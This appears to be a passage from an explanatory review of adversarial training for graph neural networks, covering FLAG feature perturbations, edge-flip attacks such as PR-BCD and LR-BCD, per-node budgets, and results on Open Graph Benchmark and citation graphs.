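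FreeLB avoids the problem by accumulating the weight gradients over all the steps and updating once. It perturbs a language model's word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the network, and it raised BERT-base's average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. FLAG uses the same update procedure. Zhu and colleagues interpret the accumulated update as training on a batch M times larger, made up of copies of each example at increasing distances from the original. Kong and colleagues call this multi-scale augmentation. They measured perturbations on a citation graph and found that PGD's were concentrated around one magnitude, while FLAG's covered a broad range.

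FLAG and FreeLB handle dropout differently. Ordinary dropout disables a different part of the network on each pass, so each step attacks a slightly different model. Zhu and colleagues, who introduced FreeLB, recommend disabling the same part throughout an update. Kong and colleagues' published code sketch for FLAG runs the network afresh at each step, which normally disables a new random part. They don't test whether keeping that part fixed would help.

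### Step sizes instead of a projection

FLAG also drops the projection that keeps PGD's perturbation within a radius ε. Kong and colleagues say they dropped it because earlier work found that large perturbations help generalisation, and because removing ε, which has no natural value for node features, leaves one fewer setting to tune.

The perturbation stays bounded even without projection. The starting noise moves each entry by at most α, and with M = 3 only two steps of size α follow before the last pass, so no entry moves by more than 3α. For a GCN on the citation graph ogbn-arxiv, α is 0.001, so a projection with ε = 0.003 would never take effect. Dropping the projection therefore does little to enlarge the perturbations, and its main benefit is simpler tuning.

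FLAG can also use a larger step for unlabelled nodes than for labelled ones. Unlabelled nodes have no loss of their own, but their features affect the predictions for labelled nodes nearby. Kong and colleagues argue that a distant node should have less influence on a prediction, so its features can change more without making the label wrong. They treat every labelled node as a target and every unlabelled node as a neighbour instead of measuring distance. This approximation is better when labels are rare.

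Kong and colleagues found that larger steps for unlabelled nodes generally improved accuracy, more clearly on ogbn-products than on ogbn-arxiv. On ogbn-products, a graph of Amazon products with labels on 8% of the nodes, they doubled the step for unlabelled nodes. With a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, an unlabelled node's features could move by up to 0.03 per entry, compared with 0.015 for a labelled node. On ogbn-arxiv, where 54% of the nodes have training labels, they used equal steps for labelled and unlabelled nodes in most of the models.

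### Results on the Open Graph Benchmark

Kong and colleagues tested FLAG on graphs from *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), a collection of large datasets whose test nodes differ systematically from the training nodes. In ogbn-products, the nodes are 2.4 million products, edges join products that customers buy together, and the model predicts each product's category. The best-selling 8% form the training set, the next 2% the validation set, and the remaining 90% the test set. In ogbn-arxiv, the model trains on computer science papers up to 2017 and predicts the subject areas of papers from 2019 onwards. In ogbn-proteins, it predicts protein functions for species that are absent from the training labels.

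These splits are much harder than random ones. GraphSAGE, the inductive model of Hamilton and colleagues, reached 94.1% accuracy on the training nodes of ogbn-products but 78.5% on the test nodes. With a random split of the same proportions, its test accuracy was 88.2% and the gap between training and test accuracy was about one point.

The table gives test results and their standard deviations with and without FLAG. The ogbn-proteins results are ROC-AUC scores, which measure how reliably a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. DeeperGCN is a GNN with many more layers than usual.

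| Backbone | ogbn-products | ogbn-arxiv | ogbn-proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | – | 71.74 ± 0.29 | 72.51 ± 0.35 |
| GCN with FLAG | – | 72.04 ± 0.20 | 71.71 ± 0.50 |
| GraphSAGE | 78.70 ± 0.36 | 71.49 ± 0.27 | 77.68 ± 0.20 |
| GraphSAGE with FLAG | 79.36 ± 0.57 | 72.19 ± 0.21 | 76.57 ± 0.75 |
| GAT | 79.45 ± 0.59 | 73.65 ± 0.11 | – |
| GAT with FLAG | 81.76 ± 0.45 | 73.71 ± 0.13 | – |
| DeeperGCN | 80.98 ± 0.20 | 71.92 ± 0.16 | 85.80 ± 0.17 |
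| DeeperGCN with FLAG | 81.93 ± 0.31 | 72.14 ± 0.19 | 85.96 ± 0.27 |

With FLAG, GAT gains 2.31 points on ogbn-products, which is about four times the larger standard deviation and so very unlikely to be chance. GraphSAGE's gain of 0.70 points on ogbn-arxiv also looks reliable. But GAT improves by only 0.06 points on ogbn-arxiv, which is no real difference, and on ogbn-proteins GCN loses 0.80 points and GraphSAGE loses 1.11. Overall, FLAG gives a moderate gain on ogbn-products, small gains on ogbn-arxiv and mixed results on ogbn-proteins.

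These results are stronger evidence than the original results for GraphAT. Kong and colleagues ran FLAG ten times with different random seeds, on test sets of tens of thousands of nodes or more. They took most baseline figures from the benchmark's public leaderboard and kept each model's architecture and training settings, including dropout. On ogbn-products, GAT scores 75.67% without dropout and 79.45% with it, so FLAG adds a further 2.31 points to a model that is already properly regularised. However, they did tune FLAG itself, using step sizes for node classification from 0.0001 to 0.02 depending on the dataset and model.

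Kong and colleagues suggest that FLAG helps models cope with test nodes unlike those in training, but the results only partly fit this idea. The shift between species in ogbn-proteins is also severe. GraphSAGE's score drops by 10 points from training to test, compared with 0.3 under a random split. Yet FLAG made GraphSAGE worse on this dataset. Comparing FLAG's gain on random and realistic splits of the same graph would test the idea directly, but the paper doesn't do this.

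The gain from FLAG also depends on how the model samples the graph. On ogbn-products, GraphSAGE gained 0.66 points when each batch used randomly sampled neighbours, and 0.52 when each batch was a subgraph sampled by random walks. With Cluster-GCN, which divides the graph into clusters and trains on a few at a time, accuracy fell from 78.97% to 78.60%. That drop is about one standard deviation, so it may be noise, but FLAG showed no benefit there. Kong and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

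FLAG also works beyond node classification. Its largest gain was in predicting interactions between drugs, where it raised a GCN's score for ranking true interactions highly from 37.1 to 51.4. *Scaffold-Aware Generative Augmentation and Reranking for Enhanced Virtual Screening* (2025) uses FLAG as a baseline in the search for promising drug molecules. For node classification, Yang and colleagues reran FLAG on smaller graphs in 2025 and found both gains and losses.

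### Is the gain due to the accumulated gradients?

To compare FLAG with its predecessors, Kong and colleagues trained the same GAT on ogbn-products with each method.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.45 ± 0.59 |
| "Free" | 79.42 ± 0.84 |
| PGD | 80.96 ± 0.41 |
| FLAG | 81.76 ± 0.45 |
| FLAG with fewer epochs | 80.64 ± 0.74 |

PGD accounts for 1.51 of FLAG's 2.31 points, so much of the gain comes from adversarial training in general. Kong and colleagues attribute the rest to the variety of perturbation sizes, and they argue that "free" training failed because its gradients were stale. Both explanations are reasonable, but the comparison doesn't isolate either cause, because PGD and "free" training used eight steps and FLAG used three. The methods therefore differed in perturbation strength as well as in how they used the gradients. On the drug-interaction task and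 a molecule-classification task, FLAG's lead over PGD was well within one standard deviation.

The last row of the table covers training time. FLAG needs three passes per update, so with the usual number of epochs it takes about three times as long as ordinary training. Kong and colleagues cut the epochs until FLAG took 91 minutes, against 88 for ordinary training. The gain shrank to 1.19 points, about half the original, so the "free" in FLAG's name is accurate only for the version with the smaller gain. That version gives the fairest comparison with "free" training, a separate method designed to take no longer than ordinary training, and FLAG still leads it by 1.22 points.

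FLAG takes about a dozen lines of code, but they are easy to get wrong. In *ResearchCodeAgent*, Gandhi, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked a system of language-model agents to implement FLAG on ogbn-arxiv from the FLAG paper's description and pseudocode. Eight of the 16 attempts produced code that ran without errors, and four of those improved on the baseline. These results are better evidence about the agents, which used language models from 2024, than about FLAG, because code that runs may still implement the method incorrectly and the graph neural networks trained for only 50 epochs.

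### Do discrete features explain the gain?

Kong and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training raises clean accuracy when features are discrete and lowers it when they are continuous, and that the type of feature matters more than the architecture. They offer three observations in support.

FLAG raised the accuracy of a multilayer perceptron, which uses each node's own features and ignores the edges, from 61.06% to 62.41% on ogbn-products and from 55.50% to 56.02% on ogbn-arxiv. The gain therefore doesn't depend on passing information between neighbours. It could still come from some property of the features other than discreteness.

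Kong and colleagues also cite evidence from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly close to black or white. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy on this dataset. But Tsipras and colleagues attribute the improvement to adversarial training regularising the model when training data is scarce. As they added examples, the benefit shrank, and eventually accuracy fell below that of ordinary training. The pixels were equally close to black or white throughout, so discreteness can't explain the reversal.

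FLAG's gains are larger on ogbn-products, where 8% of nodes are labelled for training, than on ogbn-arxiv, where 54% are. But ogbn-products has more training labels in total, about 196,000 compared with about 91,000. So if a shortage of labels also explains these graph results, the labels must be scarce relative to the variety of the test nodes rather than few in number.

The most direct evidence that the benefit depends on discrete features comes from an experiment on Cora. Kong and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the bag-of-words features to make them continuous, then trained a GCN with and without single-step adversarial perturbations. Adversarial training improved accuracy without the noise, but as the noise increased, the benefit disappeared and adversarial training began to lower accuracy. The graph and labels stayed the same, so the change in the features must be responsible. But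 Gaussian noise also obscures some of the information in the features and may itself act as a regulariser. Further perturbation might lower the accuracy of a model already trained on noisy inputs, whether or not those inputs are discrete.

A more basic problem with the conjecture is that FLAG's clearest gains in node classification occur on ogbn-products and ogbn-arxiv, whose features aren't discrete in the ordinary sense. Kong and colleagues describe the features of ogbn-products as binary bags of words. But according to Open Graph Benchmark's *Node Property Prediction* page, the dataset's creators reduced the bags of words to 100 dimensions by principal component analysis, which replaces the original entries with continuous weighted sums of them. The features of ogbn-arxiv are also continuous, because each paper's 128 features are an average of word embeddings.

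One could defend the conjecture by arguing that these features derive from words, so their possible values are isolated points. Small perturbations would then move a node into the empty space between those points without making it resemble a node of another class. This explanation is plausible and would also apply to word embeddings in language models, but it depends on how far apart the points are, which Kong and colleagues don't measure for any of the graphs.

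The results on ogbn-proteins are inconclusive. Its nodes have no features, so researchers construct them from the edges, which carry continuous confidence scores for different kinds of association between proteins. The GCN and GraphSAGE used the average scores over each protein's edges and lost accuracy with FLAG, as the conjecture predicts. DeeperGCN used the sum, which is also continuous, and gained a statistically negligible 0.16 points. When Kong and colleagues gave DeeperGCN averaged features, even large perturbations left its result unchanged. They conclude that how the features are constructed matters, and acknowledge that their explanation lacks a theoretical justification.

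### No test under attack

Kong and colleagues don't report robust accuracy against changes to features or edges. Their closest evidence is a plot of the loss around a single molecule, which they interpret as showing that FLAG regularises the loss surface. Such a plot can't show how many predictions an attacker could change.

FLAG's training procedure gives little reason to expect protection against edge attacks, because it leaves the adjacency matrix unchanged and the model never trains with a missing or added edge. On the three-node path, a FLAG perturbation with α = 0.001 could move node 2's score by at most 0.003, while deleting the edge between nodes 1 and 2 moves it by 0.4.

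## How can a network be trained against changes to a graph's edges?

A model can be protected against edge attacks by changing edges during training, but the worst edge changes are much harder to find than the worst feature changes. An edge can't move slightly along a gradient as a feature can, and the budget allows many flips at once. On Cora, 5% of the edges is 271 flips, chosen from about 3.7 million possible ones, so the number of combinations has more than 1,200 digits. The search also has to continue throughout training, because the flips that most damage the model with one set of weights may be harmless after the weights are updated.

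### Dropping edges at random

The method that takes the least compute is to delete edges at random rather than search for the most harmful changes. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, did this across the whole graph at each training step of a GCN. Unlike dropout, this changes the graph itself. Each deletion also alters the weights of nearby edges, because a GCN sets those weights by node degree.

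Dai and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained GCN and one trained with dropped edges against four attacks that delete a single edge within two steps of the target node. On Cora, the most damaging attack reduced accuracy from 81.0% to 71.2% after ordinary training, and from 81.7% to 72.5% after training with dropped edges. Dropping edges therefore raised accuracy under attack by 1.3 points, but it also raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points. On PubMed, the lowest accuracy under the four attacks was 72.3% without dropping and 72.4% with it. When only one edge can be deleted, it is feasible to find the exact worst case by trying every option. This reduced the ordinary GCN's accuracy to 70.7% on Cora and 71.8% on PubMed, but Dai and colleagues don't report the result for the GCN trained with dropped edges.

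The small gains are not surprising. If training drops each edge with a probability of 10%, the single deletion most harmful to a node occurs in a tenth of the steps, but a particular pair of deletions occurs in only a hundredth. Training also never adds edges, as a fraudster does by faking connections to reliable customers. Additions make up more than 99.8% of the possible flips on Cora.

### Letting an edge be partly present

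Xu and colleagues replaced random deletion with a gradient-based search over additions and deletions. They write the altered graph as

A′ = A + C ∘ S

where S has an entry for every pair of nodes, equal to 1 if the pair's edge flips and 0 if it doesn't. C is +1 where there is no edge and −1 where there is one, and ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The relaxation lets each entry of S take any value from 0 to 1. An entry of 0.3 creates an edge of weight 0.3 between unlinked nodes, or weakens an existing edge to 0.7. A GCN can average over weighted edges, so the loss has a gradient for every possible flip, including edges that don't exist yet.

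On the three-node path, let s be the fraction of edge 1–2 that the attack deletes. Node 2's score is then a weighted mean:

(0.2 + (1 − s) · 1.0 − 0.6) / (3 − s) = (0.6 − s) / (3 − s)

At s = 0 this gives the original 0.2, and at s = 1 it gives −0.2, as before. The slope at s = 0 is about −0.27, so deleting this edge lowers the score. The slope is +0.27 for deleting edge 2–3 and zero for adding edge 1–3. One gradient calculation therefore ranks all three flips correctly for an attack on node 2.

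Under the relaxation, a fractional attack can look harmless even though flipping the whole edge would succeed. In the example, with half of edge 1–2 removed, node 2's score is 0.04 and its class is still correct. The class changes only when s passes 0.6.

### Keeping the flips within the budget

After each gradient step, some entries of S may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, and their sum may exceed the budget. The projection replaces the entries with the nearest permitted values. It first clips every entry to the range. If the clipped entries still add up to more than the budget, it goes back to the original entries, subtracts the same number μ from each, and clips the results, choosing μ so that their sum equals the budget.

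Suppose a gradient step leaves four candidate flips among nodes A, B, C and D with these scores, and the budget is two flips:

A–B: 0.9, A–C: 0.8, B–D: 0.7, C–D: 0.4

The scores add up to 2.8. Subtracting 0.2 from each gives 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 2.

With millions of entries, some of which clip to zero, μ is harder to find by inspection. Xu and colleagues use bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain μ. In this example, the interval starts at −0.6 to 0.9. Its midpoint, 0.15, gives a sum of 2.2, which is too high, so μ must be larger. The next midpoint, 0.525, gives 0.825, which is too low. After 11 halvings, the interval is less than 0.001 wide. The number of halvings depends on the range of the scores and the required precision, so a larger graph makes each halving slower but doesn't by itself require more of them.

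To turn the result into an attack, Xu and colleagues treat each entry as the probability of a flip and draw whole flips at random, so the budget holds only on average. In the example, about 30% of draws contain three or four flips. They draw 20 times and keep the most damaging draw within the budget.

### Alternating between flips and weights

Training alternates between two updates. With the weights fixed, the algorithm takes 20 projected gradient steps on the edge changes S to raise the loss. It then fixes S and takes one step on the weights to lower the loss on the altered graph. The next round starts from the previous S instead of a clean graph.

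The published training algorithm leaves out the attack's random draws, so the weights train on a graph with fractional edges, although the attacks at test time use whole ones. This avoids the computation needed for sampling and gives a smoother loss, but it exposes training to the problem in the path example, where half a deletion looked safe. Xu and colleagues don't compare training on fractional edges with training on whole ones.

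They trained a GCN on Cora and Citeseer for 1,000 rounds, compared with 200 for ordinary training. Each round included 20 attack steps on the flips, for a total of 20,000 in addition to the weight updates. They also doubled the hidden layer from 16 units to 32, since Mądry and colleagues had found that adversarial training on images needs a larger network. With a budget of 5% of the edges, accuracy under attack rose from 72.0% to 78.0% on Cora and from 64.0% to 67.8% on Citeseer, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

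The training budget affects the result unexpectedly. The table gives accuracy on Cora in per cent, converted from the error rates that Xu and colleagues report.

| Attack budget | Ordinary training | Trained at 5% | Trained at 10% | Trained at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.9 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 78.7 |
| 5% | 72.1 | 78.0 | 76.1 | 73.5 |
| 10% | 67.3 | 67.9 | 73.6 | 69.0 |
| 20% | 59.8 | 59.9 | 63.7 | 66.5 |

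Each model improves most over ordinary training when the attack uses the budget it trained on. A model trained at 5% can be expected to fail at 10%, although the drop from 78.0% to 67.9% is steep. The small gain against weaker attacks from training at 20% is harder to explain, since the permitted set includes every smaller change. The reason may be that the search tends to use the whole budget, so the model rarely trains on a lightly altered graph. Xu and colleagues recommend training at 10%, which lowers clean accuracy by about one point. Gosch and colleagues later disputed how much of the improvement comes from the adversarial step.

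### Searching a random block of flips

The method of Xu and colleagues stores a value for every pair of nodes, which is manageable for Cora but not for much larger graphs. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) estimates that an attack of this kind needs about 20 GB of memory on PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes. For ogbn-arxiv, with 169,000 nodes, a full adjacency matrix alone would take 115 GB. Storing only the edges that exist takes 23 MB, but an attack that adds edges also has to consider pairs of nodes that aren't connected.

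Their solution, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), searches only a small random block of flips at a time:

1. Draw b pairs of nodes at random and set their flips to zero.
2. Compute the gradient for these b flips only, and take a step that raises the loss.
3. Project the flips onto the budget by bisection, as Xu and colleagues do.
4. Keep the flips that are still above zero and replace the rest with newly drawn pairs. If more than half are above zero, drop the lowest so that half the block is new.
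5. Repeat from step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the algorithm stops drawing new pairs, refines the flips it has kept and samples whole flips from them. In *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023), which uses PR-BCD as the basis for further attacks, the algorithm draws several samples and returns the most damaging one, as Xu and colleagues do.

The attack's extra memory grows with the block size b, not the square of the number of nodes. The block has to be larger than the budget to hold enough flips, but it can be a tiny share of all node pairs. On ogbn-arxiv, Gosch and colleagues used blocks of three million pairs, about 0.02% of the possible flips. Even 400 rounds with an entirely new block each time would cover less than a tenth of them.

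PR-BCD can therefore find the best combination only by luck, but many other combinations may do nearly as much damage. Geisler and colleagues' results suggest that they usually do. On Cora-ML, with a budget of 10% of the edges, the full search reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 66.2%, and PR-BCD reduced it to 64.5%. The block size mattered more on larger graphs, though running more rounds could make up for a smaller block. Like other gradient attacks, PR-BCD isn't guaranteed to find the worst case.

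### Which nodes the attack spends its budget on

Geisler and colleagues also changed the loss that the attack maximises. Because all the nodes share one budget of edge flips, a flip that only makes an already misclassified node more wrong is wasted, yet it still increases cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

For two classes, let a node's margin m be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. A node with m = −3 is already badly misclassified, and one with m = 0.5 is barely classified correctly. As the margin falls, cross-entropy rises at a rate of 0.95 per unit for the first node and 0.38 for the second, so the attack favours the first node, even though lowering its margin further can't cause a new error. Geisler and colleagues instead use tanh(−m), which is steepest at m = 0 and flattens out on both sides. Its rates are 0.01 and 0.79, so the attack favours the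 second node, which one more edge flip might push over the boundary.

The choice of loss also affects training, because the model learns only from the attacks that the inner search finds. Xu and colleagues trained with cross-entropy. Geisler and colleagues left adversarial training to future work because of the computation it requires, and Gosch and colleagues then used the tanh loss for both the attack and the weight updates.

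### Why a limit on the whole graph isn't enough

A global budget limits the number of edge changes in the whole graph but not the number at any one node. Gosch and colleagues calculate that a 5% budget on Cora-ML permits 798 edge changes, although most nodes have fewer than three neighbours. They seem to count each edge twice, once from each end. With about 2,800 nodes averaging 5.68 neighbours, the graph has roughly 8,000 edges, and 5% of those is 400.

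The concern still applies to the smaller number, 400 flips. Replacing both neighbours of a two-neighbour node takes four flips, so 400 could give about 100 such nodes entirely new neighbourhoods. When Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with global budgets of 10% and 25%, most of the nodes that the attack caused it to misclassify had received more edge changes than they had neighbours.

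Changes on this scale can alter the correct label. People can check that a perturbed photo of a cat still looks like a cat, but nobody can inspect a large graph this way. A simple statistical model that Gosch and colleagues fitted to the Cora graph gives some idea of the problem. In this model, two nodes have a 0.63% chance of being linked if they belong to the same class and a 0.15% chance if they don't. A node in class 1 is therefore 4.2 times as likely to link to another class 1 node as a node from a different class is.

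If a node in a graph with two equally common classes has two neighbours, both of class 1, the odds that it belongs to class 1 are about 4.2², or 18 to 1, ignoring features. If an attacker replaces both neighbours with nodes of class 2, the odds become 18 to 1 in favour of class 2. A model that then changes its prediction is responding correctly to the available evidence.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, tested this on synthetic graphs, where they could compute the most likely class before and after an attack. For most nodes, the most likely class had changed in a large share of the graphs that the usual edge budgets allow. Every GNN they tested sometimes kept its old prediction in these cases. They call this over-robustness, and an ordinary robustness test counts it as a success.

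Real graphs are more complex than synthetic ones, and a node's correct label doesn't always depend on its neighbours. For example, a published paper's topic doesn't change when someone corrupts its citation list. The old label is still right, but the neighbours no longer provide evidence for it, so the model can recover it only from the paper's features.

Adversarial training with a loose budget for edge changes encourages a model to ignore edges altogether, because it keeps the original label and penalises the model for following the new neighbours. In an illustration on a small social network, Gosch and colleagues found that a flexible GNN trained without a limit per node ignored the edges almost entirely.

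### Adding a limit for each node

Gosch and colleagues therefore give each node a local budget alongside the global one, usually half its number of neighbours, rounded down. A node with ten neighbours can have at most five flips, a node with two or three can have one, and a node with one neighbour can't have any. A flip counts against the budgets of both its endpoints. On the three-node path, this rule forbids all three flips, because each involves node 1 or node 3, which have one neighbour each.

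The rule may restrict changes to poorly connected nodes too tightly for some uses, since fraud may begin with a newly created account that has one contact. On ogbn-arxiv the local budget is a quarter of a node's neighbours, so nodes with fewer than four cannot be attacked directly. Gosch and colleagues note that the right limits depend on the application. Attacks can still succeed within a limit of half a node's neighbours. In *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023) found that a GCN misclassified many nodes on Cora and Citeseer after fewer changes than that.

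Local budgets make the projection much harder. When there is only a global budget, a single number μ brings the flips within the limit. Local budgets add thousands of overlapping node limits, and lowering one flip frees room at both of its endpoints, so the nearest permitted point is very hard to find. The method of Gosch and colleagues, locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent (LR-BCD), keeps the random blocks of PR-BCD but replaces the search for the nearest point with a knapsack problem, in which the aim is to pack the most valuable items into limited space. Each flip's value is its score, and it takes up space in the global budget and in the budgets of its two endpoints.

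A greedy rule gives an approximate solution. The algorithm sorts the flips by score and goes down the list, accepting each flip that fits within all three remaining budgets. Take the four candidates from before, again with a global budget of two, and now with a limit of one for each node:

- A–B, with a score of 0.9, fits. It leaves 1.1 of the global budget and 0.1 each for A and B.
- A–C, with 0.8, doesn't fit, because A has only 0.1 left.
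- B–D, with 0.7, doesn't fit either, because B has only 0.1 left.
- C–D, with 0.4, fits, since neither C nor D has used any of its budget.

The paper's main text allows a small fraction of the A–C flip, but the published pseudocode skips any flip that doesn't fit in full.

After the last round, LR-BCD goes through the list once more to get whole flips, with each flip using a full unit of budget. Because the budgets are whole numbers, the result needs no random sampling and never exceeds them.

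| Flip | Score | Global projection | LR-BCD during the search | LR-BCD at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A–C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B–D | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C–D | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

The global projection puts a total of 1.3 on node A and 1.2 on node B, so both would exceed their limit. LR-BCD respects every limit, but its two flips have a combined score of 1.3, while A–C and B–D would also satisfy every limit and have a combined score of 1.5. The greedy rule takes the highest score first, which blocks both of those flips.

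In practice, LR-BCD's greedy selection seems to be not much worse than exact global projection. When Gosch and colleagues removed the local limits from LR-BCD on Cora-ML, it did about as much damage as PR-BCD. They couldn't make the same comparison with the limits in place, which make the selection harder, because no exact method was available. The limits clearly weakened the attack. With a 25% global budget, PR-BCD reduced an ordinary GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML from 82.5% to 38.0%, while LR-BCD reduced it to 48.5%.

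### The full training procedure

Gosch and colleagues use the same training loop with either attack. The model first trains on the clean graph for ten epochs, because attacking a nearly random model would make training less stable. In each later epoch, the algorithm attacks the current model for 20 steps, converts the result to whole edge flips and updates the weights once on the altered graph, with the original labels. The model therefore trains on the same kind of graph an attacker would produce, unlike in Xu and colleagues' method.

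The algorithm also attacks the validation nodes in every epoch and keeps the weights with the lowest validation loss under attack. Choosing weights by clean validation loss could favour a model that is accurate on the clean graph but vulnerable to attack. Training stops after 200 epochs without improvement, or after 3,000 in total.

The attacks in training run for only 20 steps, so they are weaker than those in the final tests, which run for at least 400. For LR-BCD, Gosch and colleagues partly compensate by making each training step 20 times larger. Otherwise, the flips would still be small after 20 steps, and the local limits would have little effect.

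In most of the graphs Gosch and colleagues use, only 20 nodes per class have labels for training. They fill in the rest by self-training. An ordinary model first predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes, and the final model then trains on both the predicted and the true labels. This gives the attack many more nodes to target, but some of those nodes have the wrong label.

The random blocks make the procedure practical on a large graph. On ogbn-arxiv, adversarial training with LR-BCD needed less than 20 GB of memory and about ten seconds per epoch, so the maximum of 3,000 epochs would take a little over eight hours. Gosch and colleagues estimate that Xu and colleagues' method would need several terabytes of memory on the same graph.

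## Does training against edge changes make predictions robust?

Results from Xu and colleagues in 2019 suggest that training against edge changes makes predictions robust. With 5% of Cora's edges changed, adversarial training raised a GCN's accuracy from about 72% to 78%. Gosch and colleagues argue that such a transductive test can't show robustness, because the model trains on the clean version of the graph that is later attacked. They list eight earlier works on adversarial training for GNNs, including GraphAT and batch VAT, and all eight use this setting.

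### A model that stores the clean graph

Their argument starts from a deliberately trivial defence, which adds a memory holding the training graph to any GNN f. Whenever the model receives a graph to classify, it replaces that graph with the stored one before applying f. On the three-node path, deleting edge 1–2 changes node 2's score from 0.2 to −0.2 in the ordinary model. With the memory, the score stays at 0.2 because f is still applied to the stored path.

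Let E(f) be the model's error on the clean graph and E_adv(f) its error after the worst permitted attack. The first proposition is that the model with the memory, f̃, satisfies

E_adv(f̃) = E(f̃) = E(f)

It is perfectly robust and loses no accuracy. The second proposition is that this trick also solves the min-max problem. An attacker may always leave the graph alone, so E(f) can't exceed E_adv(f) for any model. If f* is the model with the lowest clean error, then for every other model f

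E_adv(f̃*) = E(f*) ≤ E(f) ≤ E_adv(f)

Ordinary training plus a stored copy of the graph therefore does at least as well as adversarial training could, so a real defender in this position should keep the copy. Gosch and colleagues point out that robustness to attacks after training matters mainly when the graph also changes for legitimate reasons, because the defender then can't discard every change.

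A trained model can come close to this solution without an explicit memory. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN, a more flexible GNN described below, on Cora with self-training and a budget of 100% of the edges. Its clean accuracy was 82.0%, and it still scored at least 80.6% under each of four attacks that changed as many edges as the graph contains. A GCN trained the same way lost accuracy quickly. GPRGNN had learned to link each node's own features to its training label and had largely stopped using the edges.

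### How self-training inflated the gain

Self-training assigns predicted labels to the unlabelled nodes, which in the transductive setting include the test nodes. The final model therefore learns the clean-graph predictions for the nodes that the attacker will target. According to Gosch and colleagues, Xu and colleagues also used self-training.

To separate the two effects, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with self-training, and with both. Self-training alone produced most of the gain in robust accuracy. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the GCN less robust. The same pattern appeared with other architectures, with a smaller training budget and on Citeseer.

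Most of the improvement reported in 2019 therefore had little to do with the search for harmful edges. Adversarial training might still work in a better setting or with a different model, and Gosch and colleagues changed both.

### Letting the model decide how much to use its neighbours

A GCN has trainable weights, but its rule for averaging over neighbours is fixed. Training can change how the model uses the average, but not how much each neighbour contributes to it.

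The three-node path shows the limitation. After an attacker deletes edge 1–2, nodes 2 and 3 have only each other as neighbours, so averaging gives them identical features and both get a score of −0.2. No choice of weight and bias can then put them in different classes.

GPRGNN separates the two jobs. A small multilayer perceptron (MLP) first turns each node's own features into a set of class scores, H. The model then combines these scores over different distances:

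prediction = softmax(γ₀H₀ + γ₁H₁ + γ₂H₂ + … + γ₁₀H₁₀)

Here H₀ is H, and multiplying each term by the normalised adjacency matrix Â gives the next, so H₁ = ÂH₀, H₂ = ÂH₁, and so on up to H₁₀. H₀ uses only the node itself, H₁ averages over its immediate neighbourhood, and each later term reaches one step further. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. GPRGNN learns the coefficients γ along with the MLP's weights. With γ₀ = 1 and the rest zero, it does not use the graph and is an ordinary MLP. A single GCN layer corresponds to using only the H₁ term. APPNP, another GNN in these tests, spreads its coefficients over all the distances but fixes them in advance.

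Suppose the model on the path gives a node's own feature a weight of 0.6 and the neighbourhood mean a weight of 0.4. Node 2's clean score is still 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.2. After the deletion it is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the class stays correct, while node 3 scores −0.44. Adversarial training can find such weights because it can adjust them in response to the attacks.

Gosch and colleagues call the combination of learned coefficients and adversarial training "robust diffusion". They also tried ChebNetII, which builds its filter from Chebyshev polynomials instead of plain powers of the adjacency matrix. Both models can approximate any filter that depends on the graph's spectrum.

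When Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN against PR-BCD, which limits only the total number of edge flips, the learned coefficients γ₀ and γ₂ dominated and the odd coefficients shrank almost to zero. Two steps can lead to a neighbour and back, so the γ₀ and γ₂ terms mostly carry a node's own information. When they trained it against LR-BCD, which also limits the flips at each node, the model kept using information from each node's neighbours.

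### Accuracy on unseen nodes

Gosch and colleagues made the new tests inductive by removing the validation and test nodes from the training graph, then adding them back for evaluation. On most graphs, the validation set had 20 nodes per class and the test set had 10% of all nodes. A defender who kept the training graph could still undo edge changes between its nodes, but would have no record of the added nodes' edges.

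The table shows accuracy in per cent on Citeseer, before and after an LR-BCD attack with a budget of 25% of the edges around the test nodes. Soft Median, a defence by Geisler and colleagues, replaces the average over neighbours with an approximate median, which is less sensitive to outliers.

| Model | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GCN | 72.0 | 45.3 |
| Adversarially trained GCN | 71.8 | 56.2 |
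| Soft Median | 72.9 | 61.5 |
| Adversarially trained ChebNetII | 75.7 | 61.7 |
| Adversarially trained GPRGNN | 73.7 | 70.1 |

Adversarial training raises the GCN's accuracy 10.9 points above the standard version's, less than Soft Median's gain of 16.2. GPRGNN gains 24.8 points, and its accuracy under attack is only 3.6 points below its clean accuracy. ChebNetII does no better than Soft Median here and does worse on Cora and Cora-ML, so learned coefficients don't guarantee success.

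GPRGNN also outperformed a standard GCN on other graphs under the same attack. It scored 70.0% to the GCN's 47.9% on Cora and 74.7% to 52.8% on Pubmed, and its clean accuracy was higher on both. On Squirrel, a heterophilous graph, it scored 33.8% to the GCN's 15.8% under attack, but its clean accuracy was 37.8%, about four points below the GCN's.

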